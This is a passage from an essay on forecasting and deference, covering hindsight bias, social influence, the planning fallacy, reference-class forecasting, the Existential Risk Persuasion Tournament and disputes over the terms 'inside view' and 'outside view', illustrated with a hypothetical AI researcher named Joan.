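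Students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got an average rating of 5.8 from students who had read that the British won, 4.1 from those who had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 from those who knew no outcome. In the second experiment, students trying to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of this fact even without knowing the outcome.

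These ratings suggest a problem for Aird's definition, which allows for other people's reasons but not their opinions. If a colleague's opinion has a similar effect, then hearing "20%" could make the arguments for delay look stronger to Joan. When she later set the colleague's number aside, the arguments would still look stronger to her, and she would sincerely report that judgment as her own.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists three in its entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial bias, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate the original findings, and Seda's team concluded that those findings had low replicability. Chen's large study is good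 evidence that the bias exists, but I do not expect Fischhoff's exact percentages to hold elsewhere.

Other researchers have found similar difficulties in markets and courtrooms. In 1989, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named one of them the "curse of knowledge". In their experiments, better-informed people who had to predict the judgements of less-informed people could not fully ignore what they knew, even when it was in their interest to do so. Trading in a market reduced the error but did not eliminate it. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that instructing jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence did not reliably stop it from affecting their verdicts, although it may help if the judge explains why they should.

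Two differences suggest that Joan should find her task easier than the students or jurors did. Fischhoff's students read the outcome as a fact and had no reason to doubt it, whereas Joan knows that her colleagues may be wrong and can remember disagreeing with them. Jurors may not even want to ignore evidence that someone is guilty, while Joan does want to set her colleagues' opinions aside. However, the students only had to ignore one sentence they had just read. Joan has to ignore years of conversations, most of which she has forgotten, and no one can compare her with a version of herself who never had them. The experiments give good reason to doubt that sincere effort is enough, but they don't show how much of her colleagues' opinion would remain in her impression.

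### Seeing other people's guesses

Experiments on social influence resemble Joan's seminar more closely, because participants see what other people think but not the right answer. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students answer factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's answers, their own answers became more alike, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how members of a group that is already biased move towards the most common answers, so that they can appear to agree while being far from the truth.

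Each person may still benefit from seeing what others think. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds and saw the others' guesses between rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

Lorenz's result does not hold for all groups either. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence on a crowd's accuracy depends on how far influence is concentrated in a few people together with how the first guesses are distributed. So listening to a respected colleague could make one research group more accurate and another less accurate.

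Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that people are thinking independently. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (*Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, 2013) observed how 59 people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing someone else's answer and how confident that person was. In a simple model built from these observations, repeated contact could make a group converge or split it. So two rival schools of alignment researchers might each consist largely of people who have influenced each other.

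All of these participants were free to change their minds, so their revisions do not show that they had lost track of what they first thought. The experimenters could measure the influence only because they had recorded everyone's first guess, and alignment researchers seldom have such a record.

### Deference that sounds like reasoning

A person can defer to someone else's view and still have a good argument for it. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalls his work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose what to do. When asked in 2016 why he worked on it, he said that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, which would eventually help people set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He could then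 have given the longer explanation, which he still considers true and useful.

Benson-Tilsen's case shows why it isn't enough to ask people for their reasons. He understood and believed his argument, but it wasn't the main cause of his choice. Relatedly, students in Fischhoff's third experiment who knew an outcome gave more reasons for their answers than students in his first experiment who didn't. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened may help people know where to look for reasons and what to accept as one.

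Benson-Tilsen thinks that many people deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way, and that as a result the community put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. He also wrote, in November 2025, that the apparent consensus that AGI would arrive within a decade was overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed. His complaint about the consensus could be right even if the forecast was good. He felt he was arguing with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". If people said they believed the forecast mainly because Alice and Bob did, he could criticise what Alice and Bob had said.

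Nanda describes a line of thought he has noticed in himself and others: everyone seems confident that AI safety matters, so they must all have excellent inside views, so forming one must be easy and I am just not trying hard enough. If more of those confident people said they were partly deferring, newcomers might draw a less discouraging conclusion. But newcomers can be hard to help. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen recalls that people at workshops went round asking established researchers what was important and what to work on. He tried to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus", but never worked out how.

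Researchers who defer to others may also adopt a belief that nobody holds. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen warns that people guess a respected person's beliefs from what that person does. Suppose Joan studies chip shortages for a year because somebody offered her a grant. A student who admires her might conclude that she thinks chips are the key to the whole question, adopt that belief and repeat it to others.

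Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy for years, did not think so much deference had been necessary. Dai listed several of Yudkowsky's judgements that had looked to him like obvious mistakes at the time, such as the idea that a small team could win a race to build AI while also taking care to make it safe. He argued that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one of them would take a career, and that he had been "just a kid" starting to think about how to help. Dai asked whether Benson-Tilsen had really deferred because he was young, or because people naturally want to defer to somebody, or because an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded was paying him. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people naturally want to defer, but said that being paid had made him feel more obliged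 not to.

Dai's objection has some force. If people had openly said they were following Yudkowsky, others would have known whose arguments to check, but somebody would still have had to check them. Benson-Tilsen's story also calls for caution, because he was describing his motives nine years later, after deciding the community's strategy had been a mistake. He may have understated his deference in 2016, but he could also be overstating it now.

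### Why people keep up appearances

John Wentworth's *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023) suggests why people conceal how little of a view is their own. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks impostor syndrome, the feeling that one lacks the expertise one is supposed to have, is usually accurate. In his view, the typical person in machine learning adjusts systems more or less at random and has no deeper idea of why some things work and others don't. He contrasts this person with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, who has models of what the important questions and obstacles are. Some of these models may be wrong, but they let Bengio experiment systematically and learn from the results.

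Wentworth thinks the real harm is that people have to pretend to understand their field. Others expect someone with a degree to understand it, and only the few people who do can tell when someone is pretending. Because pretending works, people get little room to learn. He recommends that they think of learning as their main job and say so when their models are still at an early stage.

Another researcher asked Wentworth what he had observed to support his claim about the typical person in machine learning. Wentworth replied that it was "mostly a gestalt sense" from years of contact with people in the field, and described the courses, papers, conversations and CVs that had informed it. The claim is therefore an informed opinion rather than a measurement. He also accepts that people without good models can make most of the progress in a field where success is easy to recognise. Wentworth's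 grandfather did well as an estate agent for most of his life without asking why customers chose him. Many of them had met him through town politics, and when he withdrew from it in old age, business slowed and he didn't know why. An alignment researcher with borrowed ideas could have a similar problem, and would probably take longer to notice it.

In the same reply, Wentworth explained how he judges whether someone has a *gears-level model*, meaning a model of which parts cause which effects. He imagines two people feeling their way around a dark room. One has worked out that a wall runs along one side. If she reaches for it and finds nothing, she has to reconsider everything she expected to bump into along that line. The other only remembers the spots where he has bumped into things, so a surprise at one spot teaches him nothing about the others. Someone with a gears-level model of AI progress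 should likewise be able to say what else would change if one of their predictions failed.

Joan could apply this test to herself by asking how far her 50% should move, and why, if the chip shortage ended next month. If she would have to ask a colleague, the number is probably not hers. But passing the test would show only that she understands the model. Benson-Tilsen could presumably have passed it in 2016, when he understood the case for decision theory but had chosen the subject mainly for another reason.

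### Making a rough separation useful

A researcher's independent impression and all-things-considered credence are both worth reporting even if they aren't perfectly separate. Suppose Joan's impression has unknowingly drifted a third of the way from 50% towards her colleagues' 20%, so she reports 40%. Her listeners lose some of the information she could have given them, but they would lose more if she reported only her all-things-considered credence of 35%. The drift does the most harm if everyone treats the 40% as fully independent.

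Like Barnett's Pat, people often know that an argument still seems right to them after they learn that most experts reject its conclusion. In practice, researchers tend to separate their own impressions from views that account for others' opinions only approximately. In 2019, Shah estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* calls the figure "extremely rough" and says it doesn't take other researchers' opinions into account.

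The most dependable remedy is to write an estimate down before hearing anyone else's, rather than rely on memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Joan's memory may shift in this way even if she never learns the answer to her own question. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues found in 2023 that people also misremembered their estimates after learning the values of other objects of the same kind. The same people's estimates for new objects improved, so someone who is learning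 a subject well may be losing track of what they used to think.

Suppose Joan forgot her 50% and tried to recover it from her 35% by imagining that she had never heard her colleagues' views. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome removed only about 15% of its effect on them. If Joan did no better, she would recover about two of the fifteen points and report 37%. This estimate may well be too pessimistic, for the reasons already given, but with a dated note saying "50%" she wouldn't need to reconstruct the number. The note would still reflect what she had absorbed before writing it, so it helps most when a question is new.

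Joan can also ask her colleagues to explain their reasoning before they tell her their numbers. A commenter on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* pointed out that common-law courts do something similar. People tend to give too much weight to hearsay and past crimes, so a judge decides whether the jury hears about them. The commenter suggested giving people only the evidence likely to do them more good than harm, then asking for their opinions. This is easier to arrange in a courtroom than in a field where people publish their forecasts.

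You can address influence that has already happened by looking for it and disclosing it. *Tools for deferring gracefully* lists some signs that you may be deferring: you connect the idea with a particular person, you regard it as something everyone knows, you can't easily recall the arguments or say what would change your mind, or you feel nervous about saying the opposite. Any of these is a reason to look more closely, though none is proof.

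Benson-Tilsen recommends naming the source of an idea when you repeat it. A listener can then avoid counting the source twice, and may know something about it that you don't. For example, if you name the study behind your claim that a drug causes brain bleeds, an expert may be able to tell you that its analysis was wrong. He also advises people to say which part of an opinion is their own. A newcomer who thinks that alignment is hard could say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to them think so, but that they have not tried it themselves. The listener then knows that the newcomer's own contribution is a judgement about whose writing makes sense.

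Some communities expect people to defend whatever they assert or give it up, which encourages them to pretend they have worked everything out. Benson-Tilsen would let them answer that they trust someone else on the subject, and that anyone who wants to convince them should debate that person. They should still be able to say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible errors in the person's case or a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong.

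In the discussion of *Independent impressions*, Emrik goes further, advising people whose main value to a community lies in sharing their opinions to attend mostly to evidence about how things work and, to some extent, ignore what others believe. This would make their beliefs less useful for their own decisions but their opinions more useful to everyone else. The advice may suit a few researchers who rarely have to act on their forecasts. Joan has a job offer to consider, so she would do better to keep both numbers.

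All this takes effort. A reader of the 2009 post objected that giving a citation for everything would slow conversation tremendously, and Benson-Tilsen admits that he uses his own tools only "a bit". He says the advice to separate your own part of an opinion from the rest came from "Andrew Critch or Anna Salamon", but he isn't sure which.

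## Forecasting experiments on specific plans and base rates

Joan lowered her forecast from 65% to 50% after counting how often past predictions of full automation had come true on time. Kahneman's story about the curriculum team suggests that this kind of correction improves a forecast, but one story can't show how often it helps or by how much. Psychologists have tested the idea in experiments, many of which ask students when they will finish their work.

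### When students expect to finish

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that your own project will go as planned even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe five studies of it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In one, they asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. On average the students predicted 34 days and took about 56. Those averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then.

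The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. So a forecaster would want to know both what a student predicted and how much later than predicted students usually finish.

The students expected their predictions to come true. In a study of everyday tasks, they were 74% sure on average that they would finish their academic work by the time they predicted, but they did so only 37% of the time. When Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while making predictions, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about similar work in the past, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Most students could remember missing an earlier prediction, but they tended to blame it on temporary circumstances, while blaming their friends' lateness on more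 lasting causes.

Planning in more detail can make forecasts more overoptimistic. In a later experiment on Christmas shopping, Buehler and Griffin asked some people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their shopping. These people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

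In another study, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before the deadline. Their forecast would have been almost perfect if they had used that answer and ignored everything they knew about the essay.

### Less biased but no more accurate

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the past improves predictions. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students made a prediction unprompted. Others first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described how that could happen. In a separate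 study, observers read about students from the unprompted group and predicted when those students would finish.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also related them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

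Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself, much as the curriculum expert's figures had no effect on his own estimate until Kahneman asked for them. Relating the past to the present task removed the optimistic bias, and 60% of these students finished on time, compared with 29% of students who weren't prompted. But their errors were just as large on average. Some students now predicted dates that were much too late, which cancelled out the dates that were too early. Observers were too pessimistic, and were no more accurate than the students themselves.

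The students would have been less accurate here if they had predicted from their own base rate. They said they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. Half had a week and half had two, so on that pattern they would have predicted about 9.2 days on average. They took about 6.7. A pure outside view would have been too pessimistic by 2.5 days, whereas the unprompted students were too optimistic by 1.3. Buehler and colleagues don't know why the students finished this task so much earlier than usual. Perhaps an hour at a computer was less like their other assignments than it seemed.

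*Backward planning*, a paper on a possible remedy, reports that later researchers found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. The bias is well established, but the case for replacing one's own plan with a base rate is weaker. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring what is special about the current one, but only for work that broadly resembles earlier projects. The essay assignment met that condition and the tutorial apparently didn't, although a student could easily have classed both as short assignments with a deadline.

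### Budgets for railways and roads

Large projects can go wrong in the same way. As Buehler and colleagues recount, planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a procedure called *reference-class forecasting*. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one exceeded its cost estimate, and uses the spread of those overruns to adjust the new estimate. Suppose the sponsors of a railway expect it to cost £100 million, and half of comparable railways went over budget by more than 40%. With a budget of £140 million, the new railway would have about an even chance of staying within budget, and a larger budget would improve the odds.

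In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published data on 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than their estimates on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Roads cost 20% more, with a standard deviation of 30. The typical error for rail (the square root of the average squared error) was about 59% of the original estimate, and adding 45% to every estimate would have reduced it to 38%. For roads, adding 20% to every estimate would have reduced it only from 36% to 30%, because the bias was small compared with the variation between projects.

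This calculation overstates the method's accuracy because it uses the same projects to derive the correction and to test it. A fairer test would be to derive the correction from old projects and apply it to new ones. The overrun data are strong evidence that planners underestimate costs, but weaker evidence of how accurate a corrected budget will be for any particular railway.

Some of the planners may also have understated costs deliberately. Sponsors sometimes do this to win approval, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. An adjustment based on past projects corrects for deliberate understatement as well as honest mistakes. Joan has nothing to gain from a low or high estimate, so she shouldn't expect the adjustment to help her as much as it helps a government reviewing a contractor's bid.

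### Training people to use comparison classes

Forecasting tournaments test the outside view on harder questions, about politics and economics. Between 2011 and 2015, five university teams competed in tournaments paid for by American intelligence agencies. One was the Good Judgment Project, whose members included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Each year its volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

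Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report an experiment in which the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took at most an hour. It taught people to start with a comparison class (also called a reference class) and ask how often events of that kind happen. It also covered averaging independent estimates, revising forecasts as news arrives, using statistical models and watching for common biases such as overconfidence. From the third year, it included some political science, such as who holds power and what they want.

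The project measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version in Schoenfield's example. Lower scores are better in both versions.

| Year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A forecaster who answered only yes-or-no questions and always gave the correct answer a probability of 54% would score 0.42. Raising that probability to a little over 56% would lower the score to 0.38, an improvement of about 10%. This is a small gain on any one question, but it is impressive for an hour's training, and it appeared in all four years.

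It is less clear how much of the gain came from comparison classes. In the first year, the project gave a third group a course that taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and imagine the best and worst cases. This is much closer to an inside view, and its students improved by 11%, so the only randomised comparison between the two approaches was a tie. From the second year on, the project combined both courses, so the later results don't show the effect of each.

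Chang and colleagues' evidence for comparison classes comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that cited a comparison class had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for those that cited no principle. But the forecasters chose when to tick the box. They may have done so mainly when a good comparison class was available, or the people who ticked it may have been better forecasters anyway. These averages can be misleading. Forecasts that cited a "post-mortem", meaning a review of past mistakes, averaged 1.04, probably because people review their mistakes after making them.

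Part of the benefit of training may have come from effort. In the first and third years, trained forecasters tended to revise their answers more often, and people who revised more were more accurate. Scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy also predicted accuracy.

Each year the project promoted the top 2% of its forecasters to a group it called *superforecasters*. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain how superforecasters combine a base rate with the details of a case. A superforecaster asked whether a particular American family has a pet would start with the share of American households that have one, about 62%, and only then consider the family's small house and five-year-old son. The order matters because people tend to adjust too little from their starting point, and a base rate is usually a safer starting point than the details of a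 case. Joan started with her model of AI research instead. If she had counted the past cases first, she might have ended below 50%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, invited superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, about half from each group. Participants first recorded their own forecasts and reasons without discussion. They then discussed them in teams, at first only with members of their own group and later in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

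This design recorded what people thought before they talked to each other, but even the first forecasts weren't free of other people's opinions, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI, with experts putting the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

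Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, so if they had deferred to what they thought the others believed, they would have adopted a number that was too high.

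Participants offered more ordinary explanations. One said that replies to comments often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the question. Others disliked arguing through written comments with a dozen anonymous users. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

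A smaller follow-up project makes it less likely that poor discussion explains the lack of convergence. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes bringing together 22 people with sharply opposed views. The worried group gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but the two groups again barely converged.

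The organisers also looked for questions that could settle the dispute by 2030. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only about a 1% chance. A no would therefore lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

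The two groups were closer on other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed largely about how soon the danger would arrive. Karger thinks the dispute also reflects a deeper disagreement about how fragile the world is, since people in the original tournament who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war.

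### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard by July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

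| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row, but the four results aren't separate pieces of evidence. All four depend on how quickly the same kind of system improved, so anyone who was wrong about that would probably be wrong on all of them. We therefore can't multiply the ratios between the columns to conclude that the experts are ahead by about 65 to 1. The same kind of overlap makes twenty researchers' opinions worth only a few independent ones.

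Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than the 10,000 tonnes captured that year, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'.

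Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. For these questions, a participant would have gained much more by adopting the group's median than by working out whether experts or superforecasters deserved more trust.

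The institute has since started asking for forecasts more often. In 2025 it announced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who answer new questions roughly every month. Repeated rounds should make it easier to notice when experts keep underestimating the pace of events.

AI systems can now do much of the short-range forecasting too. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a test that asks people and AI systems about events that haven't happened yet. The leading systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. Joan could therefore get a good second opinion on next year's chip production for almost nothing. It is less clear how much weight she should give an AI system's forecast for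 2032, since nobody has been able to check its forecasts that far ahead.

### Choosing a reference class for something new

The reputation of all these methods rests on questions that people can check fairly soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The 2022 tournament did not weaken their case. Participants who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than those who did badly, so we can't use their scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

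The form of a question can greatly affect estimates for an event that has never happened. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of extinction of 5%, but those who answered in odds, after seeing different examples, gave about 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the organisers didn't run the same test on them.

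An outside view also needs a reference class, and choosing one takes some judgement. Chang and colleagues discuss the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons at the time. The figure was about 13% if chemical and biological weapons also count, and about 17% among Middle Eastern countries. Analysts could have argued over which figure to use, but any of the three should have made them hesitate to say they were almost certain.

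The possible reference classes for advanced AI give base rates that differ much more. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that people can still state a probability based on the available evidence when no reference class exists, but then they have no base rate to check it against. One superforecaster in the 2022 tournament recalled that many others saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. Past AI hype is a reasonable reference class, and its use helps explain why they gave such low probabilities to what AI then achieved.

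Joan also has to choose a reference class. If she had looked at 2022 forecasts of AI performance on tests instead of past predictions of full automation, she would have found that forecasters underestimated AI every time, and she might have raised her 65%.

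## How the words "inside view" and "outside view" are used

Joan could call her count of past cases "the outside view" no matter which reference class she picked. Many of her colleagues would also use the phrase for her move from 50% to 35%, which she based only on other people's opinions, not on a reference class.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people should stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". Two years earlier he had summarised the research on forecasting tournaments and urged people to take the outside view much more often, but he had since come to think the term was doing more harm than good.

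Kokotajlo's essay opens with an unnamed person's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had seen plenty of takeoffs. A commenter defended the remark, arguing that without examples people lack a good model even more than they lack relevant reference classes. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in completely new cases. The engineers who first landed people on the Moon relied on models of how things worked, since there were no earlier landings to count.

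### Two lists of meanings

Kokotajlo listed the things he had noticed people, including himself, calling outside and inside views.

| Called an "outside view" | Called an "inside view" |
|---|---|
| Reference-class forecasting | A gears-level model |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for why that trend matters |
| Deferring to many people, such as experts in a survey or traders in a market | Deferring to a few trusted people |
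| Combining several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Having any model at all |
| Correcting for a bias | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Distrusting claims that sound strange | Intuition based on imagining the case in detail |
| Starting from a prior, even one that comes from raw intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

Shah said he had an inside view on biological anchors, the method Cotra's model uses. Kokotajlo explains that Cotra's model looks like an inside view compared with a forecast that merely extrapolates economic growth, but like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. From this, one commenter suggested that "outside" may just mean relying more on similar cases, and less on a detailed model, than the other approaches in a given conversation.

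Deference is also on both lists, which matters more for Joan. If a colleague says "my inside view is 20%", she can't tell whether he worked out the number himself or got it from two people he trusts. If he says "my outside view is 20%", he could have counted past cases himself or taken the number from a survey.

The EA Forum's entry on the two terms records another use, in which the inside view is how something seems to the person experiencing it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the term this way when he asked whether to explain depressed people's behaviour by their own choices or by brain chemistry. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay used "outside view" for the therapy technique of imagining what a wise and kind friend would advise.

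Kokotajlo compiled his lists from "fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people". The lists are good evidence that these uses exist, but they don't show how common each one is. His guess that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class also rests on feeling. Anyone could test it, at least for written uses, by drawing a random sample of uses from the forums' archives. If the true share were 20%, a sample of 200 uses would nearly always give a figure between 14% and 26%.

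### One sentence, four claims

Suppose one of Joan's colleagues says, "On the outside view, doom is unlikely", where "doom" means human extinction caused by AI. The table lists four things the colleague might mean.

| What the speaker might mean | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "People have feared that many new technologies would end humanity, and none has." | A list of those technologies, and a reason to think AI resembles them |
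| "Most of the experts in a survey think it's unlikely, and I'm deferring to them." | Evidence that these experts are good at judging such questions |
| "It sounds like science fiction, and claims like that are usually false." | Evidence of how often strange claims from comparable sources turn out to be true |
| "My friends and I all worry about AI, so I've lowered my estimate to correct for our bias." | Evidence of how large the bias is, and of any biases in the other direction |

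If a new survey found that most experts had become pessimistic, only the speaker who was deferring to experts would have to reconsider straight away. The argument from past technologies has a weakness the others don't have. If a technology had caused extinction, nobody would be left to count it, so a count of zero is less reassuring than it looks.

The four meanings also differ in what they add to Joan's evidence. An appeal to the survey adds nothing if she has already read it, but each of the other three claims could be part of a colleague's independent impression. Joan can't tell from the words "outside view" alone which kind of claim she is hearing.

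### Borrowed credit

More seriously, Kokotajlo argues that people give other methods the credit that reference-class forecasting has earned. In his view, "outside view" has become an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval whatever it refers to, and it hides how much people rely on intuition, dislike of strange claims and the wisdom of crowds. In one of his examples, someone notices a bias towards short timelines and lengthens their own "in accordance with the outside view", but chooses the size of the change by intuition and doesn't look for other biases. The original lesson was to correct a bias by using a reference class.

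He is right that this credit doesn't transfer automatically. The experiments on students' deadlines and on training forecasters tested comparisons with past cases, not whether distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction makes people more accurate.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the research was still somewhat relevant to most of the list, because it suggests that people who reason from their own causal models of complicated social matters often predict badly, so an alternative needn't be very good to be an improvement. The commenter also defended the distrust of strange claims as a rough reference class. If a stranger hands you a flyer saying that the government is hoarding entangled particles that help treat cancer, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because nearly all such flyers are wrong. But a strange claim by researchers who have studied a question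 for years belongs in a different class, and somebody would have to find out how often those claims come true. The Good Judgment Project's results also weaken the general argument against relying on causal models, since the forecasters it taught to reason about causes improved as much as those it taught to use comparison classes.

Kokotajlo also criticised a popular way of forecasting, in which people use some outside-view methods, add inside-view methods only if they feel they are experts, and average the results using intuitive weights. A commenter objected that this sounds much like Tetlock's advice to start with the outside view and then adjust. Kokotajlo answered that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust, not just experts, and that the full advice has more steps. In the full version, a forecaster breaks the question into parts, finds base rates for the parts, adjusts them cautiously, looks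 for other perspectives and repeats the process before combining the results.

Another commenter had used something like the recipe to settle on their own AI timelines, and considered it acceptable for quick work. Kokotajlo agreed that it was probably better than intuition alone, because it makes people think longer about the case. But he guessed that sorting the methods into any other two groups and averaging the results would work about as well. He knew of basically no evidence that dividing them into inside and outside views is better than dividing them at random.

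### More precise words

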